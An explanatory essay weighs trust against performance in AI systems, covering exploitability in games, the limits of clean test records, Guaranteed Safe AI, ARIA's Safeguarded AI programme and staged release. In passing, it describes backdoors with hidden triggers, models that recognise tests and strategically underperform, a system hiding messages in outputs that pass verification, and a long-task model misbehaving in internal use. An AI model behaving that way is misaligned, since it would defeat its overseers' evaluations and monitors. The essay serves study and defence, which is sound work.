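# Trust versus performance in AI systems, and whether hidden exploits can be ruled out

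## What performance, trust and exploits mean

An AI system can outperform every alternative on the cases it normally handles and still fail badly on an untested one. People who build, buy or regulate such systems therefore sometimes have to choose between a stronger system that nobody can understand and a weaker one that somebody can check.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that sets the dose of a drug. One candidate is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. It picks the best dose more often than any doctor. The other candidate is a short table of rules. The table's doses are slightly wrong more often than the network's, but a pharmacist has proved that they never exceed the safe maximum for a patient's weight.

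*Performance* is how well a system does on average over the cases it normally meets, and the network performs better than the table. *Worst-case behaviour* is how a system does when it faces the input or opponent that is worst for it. The hospital has a guarantee about the table's worst case but none about the network's. The network is an *opaque system*: people cannot follow its workings well enough to predict its behaviour on new inputs. The table is a *verifiable system*: someone can check a stated property for all cases in a stated range, not only the cases they tested.

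*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets a *specification*, a precise statement, written beforehand, of what the system must or must not do. This kind of trust is narrow because it covers only what the specification states. The pharmacist's proof is about overdoses, so a table that always prescribed nothing would also meet the specification.

Choosing the table also means that some patients get a slightly worse dose. This kind of loss is usually called the *alignment tax*, which is the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe or trustworthy, compared with the best system built without that aim.

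Some people would accept weaker performance and build only what someone can verify. Others would take the strongest system, attack it and repair whatever breaks, often through *adversarial training*, which trains a system to withstand attacks found against it. A compromise is to let an untrusted system do the work and trust only a small program that checks the result. The choice depends largely on how likely a strong system is to have a hidden weakness, and on whether anyone could find out if it did.

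### Why an exploit may be hidden

An *exploit* is an input or strategy that reliably makes a system fail. For example, a chess program has an exploit if it loses whenever its opponent opens with a certain odd move, but not if it loses one game in a thousand through bad luck. An exploit is *simple* if it takes little effort to find or describe compared with the system it defeats. One way to look for exploits is to train an agent, the *adversary*, to defeat a particular system, the *victim*.

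Many exploits arise by accident during training. Training improves a system on the cases it encounters, so a case that almost never comes up has almost no influence on the result. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) reported an unintended weakness in top programs for the board game Go. They concluded from the programs' defeat that worst-case robustness was lagging behind average-case capability.

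Other exploits are deliberate. Someone who controls the training data or the training process can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. The system behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. Someone with cryptographic tools can plant a backdoor whose trigger is infeasible for anyone else to find.

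A system may also have learned a strategy on its own that it does not show in tests. If it can tell a test from real use, behaving well only in tests earns the same score as always behaving well. The cue that the test is over then works like a trigger, though nobody planted it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) treats this as a current problem for evaluators, since models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect.

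These origins affect how much evidence a failed search gives that no exploit exists. Testers may well stumble on a weakness that training left by accident, but someone who plants an exploit will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. If the system itself reacts to being tested, more tests of the same kind may not help at all.

### Exploitability

For two-player games there is an exact measure of the worst case. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this sort has a *value*, the average payoff that a player can guarantee by playing optimally. *Exploitability* is how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed strategy, beyond what it would gain against optimal play. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

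exploitability(σ) = v − min u(σ, τ)

Here σ is the fixed strategy, u(σ, τ) is its average payoff against an opponent who plays τ, and v is the value of the game. The minimum is over every strategy τ the opponent could use. A strategy with zero exploitability belongs to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through completely. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that the only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

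Now suppose the usual opponents play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always plays paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, which averages 0.5 + 0 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. No strategy does better against these opponents. But an opponent who always plays scissors wins every game against this player, so the payoff falls to −1 and the exploitability is 1. Uniform random play averages 0 against every opponent, including the usual ones, so its exploitability is 0.

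A player can also use a strategy in between, playing paper with probability q and otherwise choosing uniformly at random among all three moves. Against the usual opponents, the random part earns nothing on average and the paper part earns 0.25, so the overall average is 0.25q. The worst opponent is again the one who always plays scissors, who wins q a game on average, so the exploitability is q. Each extra 0.01 of performance therefore raises exploitability by 0.04.

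That trade-off is exact for this family of mixtures, but other strategies achieve a better one. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, call such mixtures a useful baseline and contrast them with an approach that limits exploitability and finds the strategy that earns most within that limit. In this example, that strategy can be found with a little algebra. The q-mixture makes room for extra paper by cutting rock and scissors equally. But rock beats scissors, so cutting it leaves the player more exposed to an opponent who switches to scissors. A player who leaves rock at one third and takes all the extra paper out of scissors earns twice as much for the same exploitability, until the share of scissors reaches zero.

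| Strategy | Average against the usual opponents | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with probability 1/3, otherwise uniform | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3, never scissors | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The performance a designer gives up for safety therefore depends partly on how well they choose the compromise. That choice can matter much more in richer games. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) studied a toy version of poker in which the opponent strayed from equilibrium at many points. One of their compromise strategies captured 46% of the largest possible gain with only 6% of the exploitability required to capture all of it.

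One limit of exploitability as a measure of trust is that it can be very hard to compute. In 2014, Davis and colleagues reported that finding the best response to a single strategy in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with about 10^18 states, took 76 days of processor time. They called the same computation hopeless for the no-limit game that poker programs played in competition, which has about 10^76 states. Playing the equilibrium instead often doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to find it first. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, observe that solvers designed to minimise exploitability typically do not scale to games with complex sets of moves or many players.

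Exploitability also leaves out how hard the worst case is to find. Davis and colleagues compare two strategies that can lose the same maximum amount. One loses it whenever the opponent makes a certain opening move, while the other loses it only to one particular complete strategy. Both are equally exploitable, though an opponent would learn to beat the first far sooner. Low exploitability does not predict victory over ordinary opponents either. The winner of a limit hold'em event at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition was more exploitable than three of the programs it defeated. A buyer who expects only ordinary opponents could reasonably prefer the winner, but one who expects someone to spend months looking for its weakness should give exploitability more weight.

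### What a clean test record proves

One example is enough to prove that an exploit exists. Anyone who doubts it can run the input again and watch the system fail. A claim that no exploit exists covers every input or every strategy, including those nobody has thought of.

Such a claim can sometimes be proved. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who mixes moves gets an average of what the individual moves would get, so no mixture can do better than the best single move. Checking uniform random play against rock, paper and scissors takes three short sums and covers all of the infinitely many possible opponents, so the strategy is verifiable in the full sense. Nobody has an equally short list of cases to check for a large neural network, so people usually have only a record of tests.

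Suppose a system passes 10,000 random tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003, and any higher failure rate would make the clean record more surprising still. So the record bounds the failure rate at about 0.03% with 95% confidence. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general formula for n clean tests and a confidence level c:

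upper bound = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. It takes 299 clean tests to bring the bound down to 1% and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but even a small bound can allow many failures. After 10,000 clean tests, a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day.

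The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that later inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker breaks that assumption by choosing the input. For example, a backdoor might be triggered by one particular string of 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A random input would match it with probability 1 in 2^64, or about 5 in 10^20. A tester trying a billion random inputs every second would need about 585 years, on average, to find the trigger, while the person who planted it would need one attempt. The 0.03% bound would still be true of this system, but it would not protect against that person.

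Better statistics do not remove this gap. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for a developer who tests a system, looks at the failures and must decide whether to continue. It puts an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, much as a naturalist might estimate the chance that the next animal will belong to a new species. The bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it looks good enough, whereas the simple formula holds only for a number of tests fixed in advance. But Li, Hays and colleagues accept that some failure modes may stay unseen however long the testing lasts. The algorithm limits only the probability of meeting one in normal use. The 64-bit trigger is so improbable in normal use that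 the bound could correctly fall low enough for the developer to stop testing with the backdoor still in place.

One possible alternative to sampling is a *mechanistic estimate*, an estimate of a network's behaviour deduced from its structure without running it on samples.

A clean test record is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research laboratory, calculates the difference for a test of 520 prompts. If a system does harm on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100,000 and half that, it shifts the odds by only about 0.3%. A clean result for rare events provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could ever get the system to produce the harmful output, whereas one reproduced failure nearly settles that question.

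Testers can search for exploits instead of sampling prompts at random. Kaur's calculation suggests that a good search can provide far more evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a search would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. One failed search would then favor the system being safe as strongly as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm would favor a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. A search that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence of safety, however high its success rate. Testers seldom know how often a search would have found a kind of exploit that nobody has seen before.

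Even this evidence is weaker if the system can recognise tests. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all its answers in the test come from that policy. The total evidence those answers can provide is therefore limited, and the tester cannot get past that limit by running more tests and adding up the results as if they were independent.

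## The case for building only systems that can be verified

Tests cannot show that an opaque system has no exploit, so some researchers want developers to stop building systems whose safety depends on tests. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) distinguishes making AI safe from making safe AI. The first means taking a finished system and looking for ways to control it, which Russell considers as hopeless as waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents harmless. To make safe AI, developers choose a design whose safety follows from the way it works. Russell says that designers who do this properly don't have to test the result at all.

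Russell calls one such approach *well-founded AI*. Its builders would combine parts they understand in ways they understand, so they could analyse the whole system as engineers analyse a nuclear power plant. They might use *probabilistic programming*, in which a programmer writes down what can cause what and how likely each effect is, and the computer draws conclusions from the evidence. A reader can find and question a particular assumption in such a program, whereas the billions of trained numbers in a large neural network contain no list of assumptions.

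He would require developers to prove before release that their system will not cross *red lines*, which are clearly defined things that a system must never do. He does not ask for proof that a system is safe in general, because he thinks "safe" depends too much on context and culture to be defined. His examples of red lines are a system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on building biological weapons. Some of these are much easier to specify than others. A developer can define unauthorised copying in terms of files and network connections, but whether a page of chemistry counts as advice to a terrorist depends on who reads it and what they already know.

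Russell argues that a company that cannot prove its system safe should build a different kind of system. By his account, the industry objects that companies cannot make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, and that a country that demanded such statements would lose to China. He replies that the companies chose the technology that makes such statements impossible. He illustrates this with a story in which the aviation industry gives up on machines and breeds birds large enough to carry passengers. The regulator won't certify the birds, because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the rules. The comparison with aviation supports him only in part, because aircraft manufacturers test their designs heavily as well as understanding them.

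Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that a complex system nobody has proved safe very probably has vulnerabilities, and that a sufficiently capable AI system would find and use them. Testers can protect a system only if they find its weaknesses before an attacker does, which becomes less likely as attackers improve. A proof covers every input in its range, including those only a very clever attacker would think of, so the attacker's skill doesn't matter as long as the attack stays within what the proof covers.

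### World model, specification and verifier

Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro and fourteen other researchers later proposed a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The name refers to systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which their builders produce from three components.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how each action the AI system might take would affect the world. Without one, people can only verify facts about the system's outputs. For example, a pharmacist needs a model of the body to prove that the dose a program prescribes never stops a patient's heart, but not to prove that the dose never exceeds 50 milligrams.

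The safety specification sets out which of those outcomes are acceptable. It can include probabilities, such as a limit on how often a certain kind of accident may happen in a year. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose these limits, ideally through collective deliberation.

The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Ideally it produces a proof that other people can check. When nobody can find a complete proof, it may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of failure.

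Builders can do each of these jobs with more or less rigour, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options. For world models, they place a trained simulator that nobody can interpret near the bottom, causal models that human experts have fully audited higher, and models formally verified against the laws of physics higher still. For verifiers, the scale runs from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read. They count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier at least puts a known limit on how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

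### A grid controller, step by step

A simplified electricity grid shows how the components work together. Suppose an island runs its grid at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use, and falls when they produce less. A large battery can absorb or release up to 4 megawatts. Every second, a neural network sets how much power the battery absorbs or releases, with the goal of earning as much as possible by buying electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive.

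The engineers' world model is a formula for the frequency one second later:

x′ = x + 0.1(u + d)

Here x is the current deviation from 50 hertz, x′ is the deviation a second later, u is the battery's output in megawatts (negative when the battery absorbs power), and d is the surplus or shortage on the rest of the grid. The engineers assume only that d always lies between −2 and 2 megawatts, and they require the guarantee to hold for every value in that range.

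Their specification is that the frequency must always stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, so x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier then only has to check that the battery keeps x + 0.1u between −0.3 and 0.3 whenever the frequency starts inside the permitted band. The rest of the grid can move the frequency by at most 0.2 hertz in a second, so the new deviation can't exceed 0.5 hertz. The frequency therefore stays inside the band after one second and, by the same argument, after every later second. For example, the battery doesn't have to act at 50.3 hertz, but at 50.5 hertz it has to absorb at least 2 megawatts, which is within its capacity.

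The network still has to obey this condition. The engineers could try to prove that it does for every input, which requires algorithms for verifying networks. Alternatively, a small program could check each decision before the battery acts on it. If the network proposed a forbidden amount, the program would instead use a simple backup rule, u = −8x, which always meets the condition. With this second design, nobody has to understand the network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this, since their framework does not depend on how the AI system was produced.

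The guarantee costs some performance. At exactly 50 hertz, the network may use only 3 of the battery's 4 megawatts for trading. A more cautious assumption about the rest of the grid costs more:

| Largest surplus or shortage assumed | Battery may do nothing while the deviation is within | Power it must absorb at 50.5 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| 2 megawatts | 0.3 hertz | at least 2 megawatts |
| 3 megawatts | 0.2 hertz | at least 3 megawatts |
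| 4 megawatts | 0.1 hertz | 4 megawatts, its full capacity |
| 5 megawatts | no safe choice at the edge of the band | more than its capacity |

The last row shows that the method is useful even when it fails to produce a guarantee. Before anyone switches the system on, the engineers learn that no controller, however intelligent, could keep the frequency within the band under that assumption, so they need a bigger battery or a looser specification.

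The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system that meets the specification according to the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At one step per second, this probability is at least about 92% for a whole day (86,400 steps) if ε is one in a million, and at least about 97% for a whole year if ε is one in a billion.

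The engineers can't calculate ε from the formula, so they need evidence about the island. If they had only a record of past seconds, they would face the same limit as someone with a clean test record. They would need about three billion seconds without a violation, or 95 years, to support an ε of one in a billion at 95% confidence. They may have better evidence, such as knowing that no generator or customer on the island is larger than 2 megawatts, but two generators might still fail together.

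### The dispute over the world model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing program Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework moves the problem without solving it. He points out that someone now has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

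The grid formula illustrates his worry because it mistakenly ignores that a battery can fill up. If the rest of the grid has a steady surplus of 2 megawatts, the battery must absorb about that much, and an empty battery that can store 8 megawatt-hours is full after four hours. The frequency then rises above the permitted band, although every step of the proof is correct.

Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI accept that a guarantee is about a model and not about the world, but they reply that a model can be *sound* without being exact. A sound model covers everything that can happen, even if it also covers many things that can't. If the island's frequency meter can be wrong by 0.01 hertz, the engineers can tighten the limit on the battery's contribution from 0.3 to 0.29, and the guarantee holds whatever the true frequency is. This answers critics who say that a proof about the physical world would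 need complete data about its starting state.

It doesn't solve the problem of the full battery, because the engineers left the battery's charge out of the model altogether rather than choosing too narrow a range for it. No calculation inside the model would reveal the omission, and nobody can prove that a model of the world has no omissions, so a person has to notice what is missing.

The defenders also propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious controller when the two differ. Critics like this idea but point out that the monitor is needed only because the guarantee covers the model rather than the world itself. The monitor's value also depends on the backup. On the island, it might detect the problem only when the frequency stopped responding to the battery, which the backup rule also uses. A backup that could shut down a generator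 would be more useful.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this objection applies to any way of making AI safe. Testing also relies on assumptions about the world, usually that later conditions will resemble the tests. A world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on testing alone, because an engineer who reviews the grid formula can ask where it includes the battery's charge, although the engineer may not think to ask.

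Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could threaten humanity only if it could make complicated plans that worked reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside an opaque system, where no one could audit it. They themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of those behaviours.

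This works well for customers on an electricity grid, because the engineers need only a limit on how much power people use, but it works badly for a chatbot. Almost any useful answer could lead some reader to do harm, so a verifier that had to allow for every possible reader would reject nearly all answers.

### The dispute over the specification

The specification can also leave something out. Suppose the grid controller could disconnect customers as well as use the battery. It could then keep the frequency within the band by cutting off a hospital, and the engineers' proof would still hold. The engineers could add a rule to protect hospitals, but they would also have to remember people on dialysis at home. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure which normally tracks what people want may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it, and that a specification may therefore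 have to be very accurate.

Defenders reply that the specification can list only the states the system must avoid, rather than everything people value, and that it can be stricter than necessary. A stricter specification is often easier to write, but it reduces performance somewhat. For example, a rule that the controller may never disconnect anyone would protect the hospital and the dialysis patients without a definition of harm, but it would also remove an option that a good operator might need in an emergency.

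Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines that make DNA should come with proofs that AI systems can't use them to make dangerous sequences. The difficulty of such a proof depends heavily on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds takes the proposal as a demand to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, and estimates that this would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders of the proposal want to prove only that the machine makes nothing outside a list of permitted sequences drawn up by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove this without simulating a human body. The proof wouldn't cover the board's judgement, however, so if the board listed a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine could still make it.

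Some more ambitious defenders suggest that modelling how a virus's proteins interact with the surface of human cells could rule out infection without simulating the whole body. They acknowledge that this test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system they would build around it is beyond current capabilities. The narrower version with a list is therefore much closer to something a regulator could require.

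A correct proof is useful only if it describes the device the buyer has. A manufacturer could publish a proof for one device and sell another, or an attacker could alter the hardware after delivery. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with simple components, such as sensors and memory chips, and proving that each one meets its specification and reveals tampering. Engineers would then build larger systems from these components and check the combined proofs. The proofs would still depend on a model of the hardware and of what an attacker can do to it.

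Critics also worry that a capable AI system could hide something in an answer that passes verification. At 50 hertz, the grid controller may choose any output from −3 to 3 megawatts, and it could encode a message in the decimal places. One proposed defence is to accept an answer only with a proof that no other answer meets the specification. The system could then give only the correct answer or none, which limits the message to one bit. On the grid, though, a rule that permitted only one output would also remove the network's freedom to trade. The specification would have to define the best trade precisely enough to leave a single answer, so it would be harder to write.

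### What the two sides concede

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion trained numbers, is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI largely agree, and they would verify a system's proposed actions instead of the numbers inside it, much as the small program on the island checks each decision. They concede that their approach cannot ensure complete safety, does not give an AI system good goals and is unsuitable for chatbots. They recommend it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

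Critics accept that proofs have made important software more reliable. Engineers used formal tools to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, for example, although the proof did not cover the landing itself. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be part of a wider portfolio. He also broadly supports using AI to develop verified software, as long as people don't treat this as a substitute for work on the safety of general systems.

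Critics and supporters still disagree about how much these feasible cases would help. Critics complain that supporters use closed, well-understood areas to show that the approach can work, but use the most powerful AI systems to show why it matters. Those systems write and talk to people, and supporters admit that formal models are weakest there. Supporters answer that many narrow applications could add up to a wide one. They also expect secure power grids and computer networks to limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do, even if the AI system is unverified.

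That is a reasonable case for funding the work, but a weaker one for building *only* verifiable systems, because it leaves open what developers should do outside those areas. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform explicit software at the tasks it does best, and therefore expects people to keep building opaque systems whose risks someone will have to deal with. Russell admits that his preferred alternatives are not yet ready to replace the products people use, so a regulator who insisted on proof today would be asking people to give up some of those products, at least for a time.

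One way to reduce this loss is to keep the opaque system but require a proof with each answer, so that only the proof checker has to be trusted. Two versions of this idea are Russell's *formal oracles*, which can only take mathematically correct steps of reasoning, and *proof-carrying code*, which lets a computer reject any program without a valid proof.

### The UK programme and its change of course

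The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made the most direct attempt to put the framework into practice. David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author, directed its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024. According to Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade people that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a program that blocks any output it cannot verify.

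ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for this system, but dropped the plan in November 2025. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the new team was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. He had already concluded that he would probably reject all the applicants. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked him why they didn't simply stop, he quickly agreed to stop.

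ARIA moved the money to a general toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. It later also cancelled the next funding round for AI systems that control physical processes. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page gives a more fundamental reason than speed. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to provide powerful AI than a general chat service. This mattered most if companies might keep high-risk systems off the open market, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

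None of these reasons implies that anyone tried a gatekeeper on a real grid and it failed, but the decision means that the programme will produce less evidence about whether one would work. ARIA let its existing projects on physical applications continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Another project, which the University of Oxford (2025) announced, was to develop formal guarantees for AI systems that analyse business processes. Ammann still lists grid balancing among the uses she hopes to reach.

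For now the programme concentrates on cybersecurity, where the world model is easier to build. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026), offers £20 million for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. ARIA argues that an attacker who can only send data over a network has to make the software do something its designers didn't intend, which is impossible if they have specified the permitted behaviour and proved that the software stays within it. ARIA excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit incorrect settings, corrupt suppliers or use physical side effects of the hardware. It estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks.

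There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. HACMS, an American research programme, used it to protect vehicles including a crewed helicopter, and the protected systems withstood intensive attacks by professional testers. The main obstacle to verification has been the labour it requires. ARIA reports that researchers spent about 27 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system core with only 9,300 lines of code.

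AI may reduce this cost by writing proofs, which a small program can check so that nobody has to trust the AI. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language designed for verification, but on only 44% and 27% in two other formal languages. Newer models may already do better. However, the benchmark's designers supplied the specifications, so the results do little to settle the harder dispute.

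ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the engineers may have overlooked a form of attack, and that their assumptions may fail in practice. It therefore plans to have an independent team attack every verified system. Developers spend six weeks building and proving a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone spends another week reviewing the results. Russell hoped that a properly designed system would need no tests, but ARIA is paying for both proofs and attacks. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and she is funding tools to help people audit both. Hatfield-Dodds sees the difficulty in a similar place, but Ammann draws a more hopeful conclusion.

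By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* notice offered each further team £2.5–3.5 million, with the next deadline at the end of that month. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, teams can apply at any time while the call is open, and ARIA reviews proposals every quarter. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

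Dalrymple remains a technical adviser, but his priorities have changed. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has since turned to an approach based on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. His lower estimate makes guarantees seem less urgent to him, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can produce them.

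Work outside ARIA suggests that its bet on software is plausible. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped to prove important security properties of parts of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. When the researchers tested the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and could not complete the proof. People reviewed the work at key stages, and the project did not cover the whole Signal app. Signal's developers had already verified some of the code, which sped up the analysis, so software without that preparation might well take longer.

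## The case for the stronger system, tested and repaired

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, used surgery to argue that people should sometimes accept an opaque system. He asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between an AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked but cured 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal. An engineer couldn't prove either surgeon safe, because nobody can write the specification for removing a tumour that such a proof would require.

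A ban on the AI surgeon would leave 100 more of every 1,000 patients uncured, since the human fails to cure 200 and the AI fails to cure 100. This harm is easy to overlook because the human surgeon only makes the errors that surgeons ordinarily make. The human isn't fully transparent either. Hinton told *Wired* in 2018 that people can't explain how they do most of the things they do, and that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform.

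The argument depends on a fair comparison. Suppose both surgeons cure 95% of early tumours and 45% of late ones, so they are equally good. If 90% of the AI's patients have early tumours, but only 70% of the human's do, the AI will cure 90% overall and the human 80%, as in Hinton's example. A randomised trial avoids this mistake because it assigns patients to surgeons by chance.

A good trial also limits how much a hidden weakness can matter to ordinary patients. If the AI kills everyone with a rare arrangement of blood vessels that one patient in 1,000 has, its cure rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Patients don't choose their anatomy to exploit the weakness, so these failures would stay rare. Human surgeons have bad days at different times, but a bad update could disable the AI surgeon in every hospital on the same morning, which would matter more.

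The philosopher Alex London gave a fuller version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Some critics thought doctors would betray their responsibilities if they relied on recommendations that nobody could explain. London replied that medicine already relies on many treatments without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism remains uncertain. He argued that when people understand causes poorly, verifying that something works can matter more than explaining why.

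A convincing explanation can also be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often preceded sudden death, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo, and more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

London wanted regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which it had been tested, rather than have doctors trust any system that performed well on average. This is easier with drugs than with AI. Lithium has the same chemistry in a clinical trial as in ordinary treatment, and a pill made next year will have the same chemistry as one made today. But some AI systems can recognise tests, and developers often replace AI systems within months.

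### Testing in stages

Doctors and regulators partly make up for what they don't know about a drug by monitoring it after trials. Doctors report side effects, and regulators withdraw drugs that prove dangerous. AI developers who rely on testing do something similar.

They start with threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds recommends over formal world models. He also doubts that developers could avoid the problem by building only limited tools. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he points out that a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry it out.

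OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the closest attention to capabilities that could cause harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in this group. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too.

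The word "measurable" excludes any danger that nobody knows how to test for. Long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards both turned out to matter in 2026, but in 2025 OpenAI had left them on a separate list of research topics for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

The next step is *red-teaming*, in which people or AI systems attack a product to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Developers then use *staged release*, which gives a system more users and more access in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: closed research environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

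A case from 2026 shows why the middle stage is useful. OpenAI gave some employees a model designed for long tasks, and it failed in ways that pre-release tests had not revealed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session, since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. OpenAI then restored limited access.

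One cause was that the model retained its instructions less reliably as a task went on. When OpenAI trained it to retain them, it stayed within its limits for longer. This repair made the model safer and more capable, so making a model more trustworthy doesn't always reduce its performance.

The evidence for the new monitor is weaker. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. But engineers had designed the safeguards after studying those failures, so the replay provides little evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of failure. Repairs can also fail against an opponent who adapts, as researchers found in the game of Go.

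### Safety cases

Developers can combine their tests, safeguards and monitoring in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where accidents can kill people.

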